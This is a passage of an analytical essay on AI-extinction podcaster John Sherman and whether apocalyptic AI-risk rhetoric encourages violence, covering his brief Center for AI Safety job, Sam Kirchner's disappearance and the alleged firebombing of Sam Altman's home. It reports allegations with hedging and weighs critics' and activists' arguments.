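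Liability is also poorly suited to preventing human extinction, the danger Sherman cares about most, because a company pays after it has hurt someone, and by then nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits over smaller harms might make developers more cautious in general, but they might equally lead developers to fix the chatbot and keep working on superintelligence.

Sherman seems to accept some of this. According to the Brussels notes, he thinks laws and treaties "alone" won't save us, which is a milder claim than the title of the Sparber episode. In *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, an appeal for the nonprofit GuardRailNow, he also asks for money partly to encourage leaders to adopt safety measures. An American jury or a Virginia zoning board has little power over a developer in China, which is a good reason for PauseAI to keep asking for a treaty.

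## Does this kind of coverage encourage violence?

Critics argue that constant talk of imminent extinction, Sherman's main subject, pushes unstable people towards threats and attacks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in May 2025 and soon dismissed him over a remark about people destroying AI labs. That November, police were looking for Sam Kirchner of StopAI, a former guest of Sherman's, after callers reported that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

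### A short career as a spokesman

The Center for AI Safety announced that Sherman would be its national spokesperson and lead a team making video ads, new podcasts and grassroots campaigns. It said some of the shows would use humour and "parental instinct" to reach people who don't follow AI policy. The announcement also quoted Sherman describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", so the center already knew that he spoke bluntly.

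On 12 May the notes to episode 65, reprinted by My Podcast Data, gave Sherman's new title. He held it only briefly before the Center fired him, as Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, revealed.

On an online forum for effective altruists, someone who opposed the dismissal wrote that Sherman had predicted the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the size of the risk. According to a critic of Sherman, he had endorsed arson, saying that people should burn down the labs and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder.

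Both versions are paraphrases, so they can't settle what he meant, but he seems more likely to have been making a prediction. One defender said that Sherman hadn't called for violence, and the critic replied that the effect on unstable listeners mattered more than the literal words. Even a prediction that people who understood the danger would attack the labs isn't quite neutral, because a listener who thinks he understands it may wonder why he hasn't attacked them.

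Several people on the forum thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and made its critics look right. One asked why it had hired Sherman in the first place. Another, more sympathetic, suggested that somebody needed to say such things, but perhaps not the spokesman of a group that needs allies to pass laws.

The critic replied in November 2025 that a public speaker is responsible for how the most troubled people in the audience might hear him. The critic pointed to the Zizians, a small group with roots in the Bay Area's AI-risk circles, and linked them to as many as six deaths. But City Journal, which is critical of StopAI, describes the Zizian murders as apparently the product of petty grievances or psychosis, with no immediate connection to AI activism.

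The forum argument then turned to American incitement law, which didn't help much because both sides agreed that Sherman's remark was legal. A few days later OpenAI locked down its offices, and the critic came back to say that the warning had been more prescient than intended.

Sherman released episode 66 in June, soon after losing the job, so its statement against violence seems like a response to the people who had wanted him gone. He doesn't seem to have broken with the Center completely. In September, the notes to his hunger strike episode, reprinted by Play Podcasts, still directed listeners to its petition.

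### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has followed StopAI since 2024. Her December 2025 Techdirt article, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, identifies the missing episode 49 as an interview with Kirchner called "Go to Jail to Stop AI", which Sherman deleted after Kirchner disappeared. Sherman also took down *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, which had about 60,000 views. Weiss-Blatt kept copies of both.

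In the interview, Kirchner said a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. The podcast promoted the episode with his line "I'm willing to DIE for this" and his wish for a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". He was talking about risking his own life and using the courts, not about hurting anyone. But someone who sincerely believes a company is murdering his family may eventually turn to violence.

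According to StopAI, in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also made statements renouncing nonviolence, and the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. StopAI said it kept him away from the money, warned the police and expelled him. When members met him later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. On the morning of Friday 21 November, they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop left behind.

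OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place that day, and to take off their badges when they left. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". An opinion piece, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), adds that callers said he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons. StopAI, however, said it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he had a weapon or any means of getting one.

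The following July, Kahan (2026) still called the disappearance mysterious in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, an Israeli report on hard-line activists. No court has tested the allegations, and the activist who disappeared may never have intended to attack anyone.

Sherman appealed to him in public: "Sam, do not do anything violent. Please." He added that violence would "fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". Violence had been ruled out on principle in episode 66, but here Sherman argued from its results. That was probably the right argument to use, because a person who thinks everyone is about to die can talk himself out of a moral rule but still has a reason to care whether his plan would work.

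The deletions are harder to judge. Sherman may not have wanted to keep promoting a man whom police described as possibly armed and dangerous, which would be reasonable. But he also removed the best evidence of how he had handled the interview. When a guest says that criminal records no longer matter, a good interviewer asks what the guest would refuse to do. Sherman may have asked this, but most people can no longer check.

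### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the place down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

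Moreno-Gama was a community college student who worked part-time at a pizzeria. In his writings, he called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said he had tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

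He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and carry a sentence of 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

His public defender said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers weren't asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

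Police also tried to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Both PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had visited both groups online. About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, and he posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. One, from 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

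Elmore told Goldman that this was a global server, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and that he never got further towards becoming a volunteer. She felt people were using the connection to smear her group.

On StopAI's forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" StopAI said that he got a firm yes and never posted again. This supports the group's claim that it takes nonviolence seriously. It also shows that he was thinking about violence when he joined or soon afterwards, and that a ban on violent talk can remove someone from a forum without changing his mind.

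### Can a warning radicalise people without calling for violence?

Weiss-Blatt argues that warnings of doom can encourage violence even if nobody tells followers to attack. An anxious young person looking for a purpose hears that everyone will soon die and that a few identifiable people are responsible. If he believes both claims, almost anything he does to stop them looks like a small sacrifice. The example she gave Goldman was Sherman's documentary, in which, she said, Elmore urges activists to understand how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt said Elmore is "never advocating violence" but is "raising the stakes about doom".

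In December 2024, almost a year before Kirchner disappeared, she asked on Twitter whether StopAI was creating "the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people in a campaign against modern technology. She was worried about the right group, but it was a loose prediction, since she didn't say who would do what.

The documentary is a weaker example than some other material she found. In September 2024, StopAI's other founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". The actions he is known for since then, blockades and a hunger strike, have been nonviolent. But his statement comes much closer to justifying murder than a sign about smarter-than-human AI does, and he published it a month before Sherman released the Kirchner interview.

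Weiss-Blatt also thinks the warnings are false, and this affects her argument more than she admits. If superintelligence poses no threat of extinction, the warnings frighten vulnerable people needlessly. If it does, the warnings can still harm some listeners and lead a few to violence, but staying quiet could lead to far more deaths.

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about one-sided interviewing is more convincing. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she wrote that Daniel Roher's AI documentary "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". The same is true of many of Sherman's episodes. He could question activists harder without playing down the danger.

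Sherman is not the only source of apocalyptic talk. RealClearMarkets includes AI companies' chief executives among those whose warnings echo violent manifestos. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* makes a similar case, and also blames the industry for racing ahead while it issues the warnings. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said after the attack that some of the public conversation about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". He has an obvious interest in people being less alarmed about his company.

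Fears other than extinction also seem to lead to violence. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better…'* (Angelo, 2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre. The councilman said someone fired 13 bullets into the house and left a "no data centers" sign at the door. Sherman has begun to talk less about extinction and more about data centres, but that wouldn't necessarily make his audience any safer.

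### The activists' replies

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily lump groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the peaceful groups. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar view, that PauseAI and StopAI reflect real public concern and don't necessarily lead to radicalisation.

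This is a good defence against guilt by association, but it only partly answers Weiss-Blatt. She already accepts that Elmore is peaceful, and her claim is about how a peaceful message affects a few of the people who hear it.

Lubrano argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) also warns against treating legitimate worries about technology as a security threat. If he's right, shutting activists out of public debate could produce more attacks.

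Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because such work gives people "something other than violence to do". Protest groups have many frightened people to organise. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarises a report that young people in the Bay Area are leaving careers for think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups.

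Kirchner is an awkward case for Sizemore, because he had plenty of nonviolent work to do and allegedly gave up on it anyway. But his colleagues noticed the change in him and called the police, and StopAI alerted the AI companies' security teams. Someone who grows frightened alone has no colleagues to do this. It's hard to say how many people activism has kept peaceful, since they don't make the news.

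### Does anything tie Sherman's show to either man?

Establishing a causal link would require evidence that one of them watched the show before he changed, and that it affected him. Viewing histories, private messages or his own account could provide it. To test the wider claim, researchers could randomly assign people to watch an episode about imminent extinction or a calmer one about AI, then measure how far each group excuses violence. But they would learn little from this about the very rare person who commits violence.

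Sherman interviewed Kirchner, but the timing doesn't suggest that the show radicalised him. Kirchner had co-founded StopAI and blocked OpenAI's entrance before Sherman released the interview. The alleged assault came 13 months later, in a dispute over money. The podcast could still have rewarded him for talking that way. He said in the promotional quotation, "What I want to do is get on the news," and Sherman gave him more than an hour on the show.

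Published accounts of Moreno-Gama's case mention PauseAI's server and StopAI's forum, but they don't mention *For Humanity* as something he followed. His line about being "close to midnight" resembles the title of Sherman's film, but this is weak evidence of influence because the Doomsday Clock made midnight a common image for catastrophe long before either of them used it. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, it would also be hard to separate the effect of anything he watched from that of his illness.

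Sherman himself is an example of someone whose life this kind of rhetoric changed. The *Time* article that alarmed him in 2023 included a call for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and he responded by starting a podcast.

He released the interview with Roher on 14 April 2026, four days after the attack, under the title "The Filmmaker Who Sat Across From Sam Altman - And Walked Away With Nothing". He may well have recorded it earlier. Neither that title nor the title of the next episode, on data centres, mentions the attack, and Play Podcasts has no notes for either episode. His plea to Kirchner, made five months before the firebombing, is still his most direct public appeal against violence.
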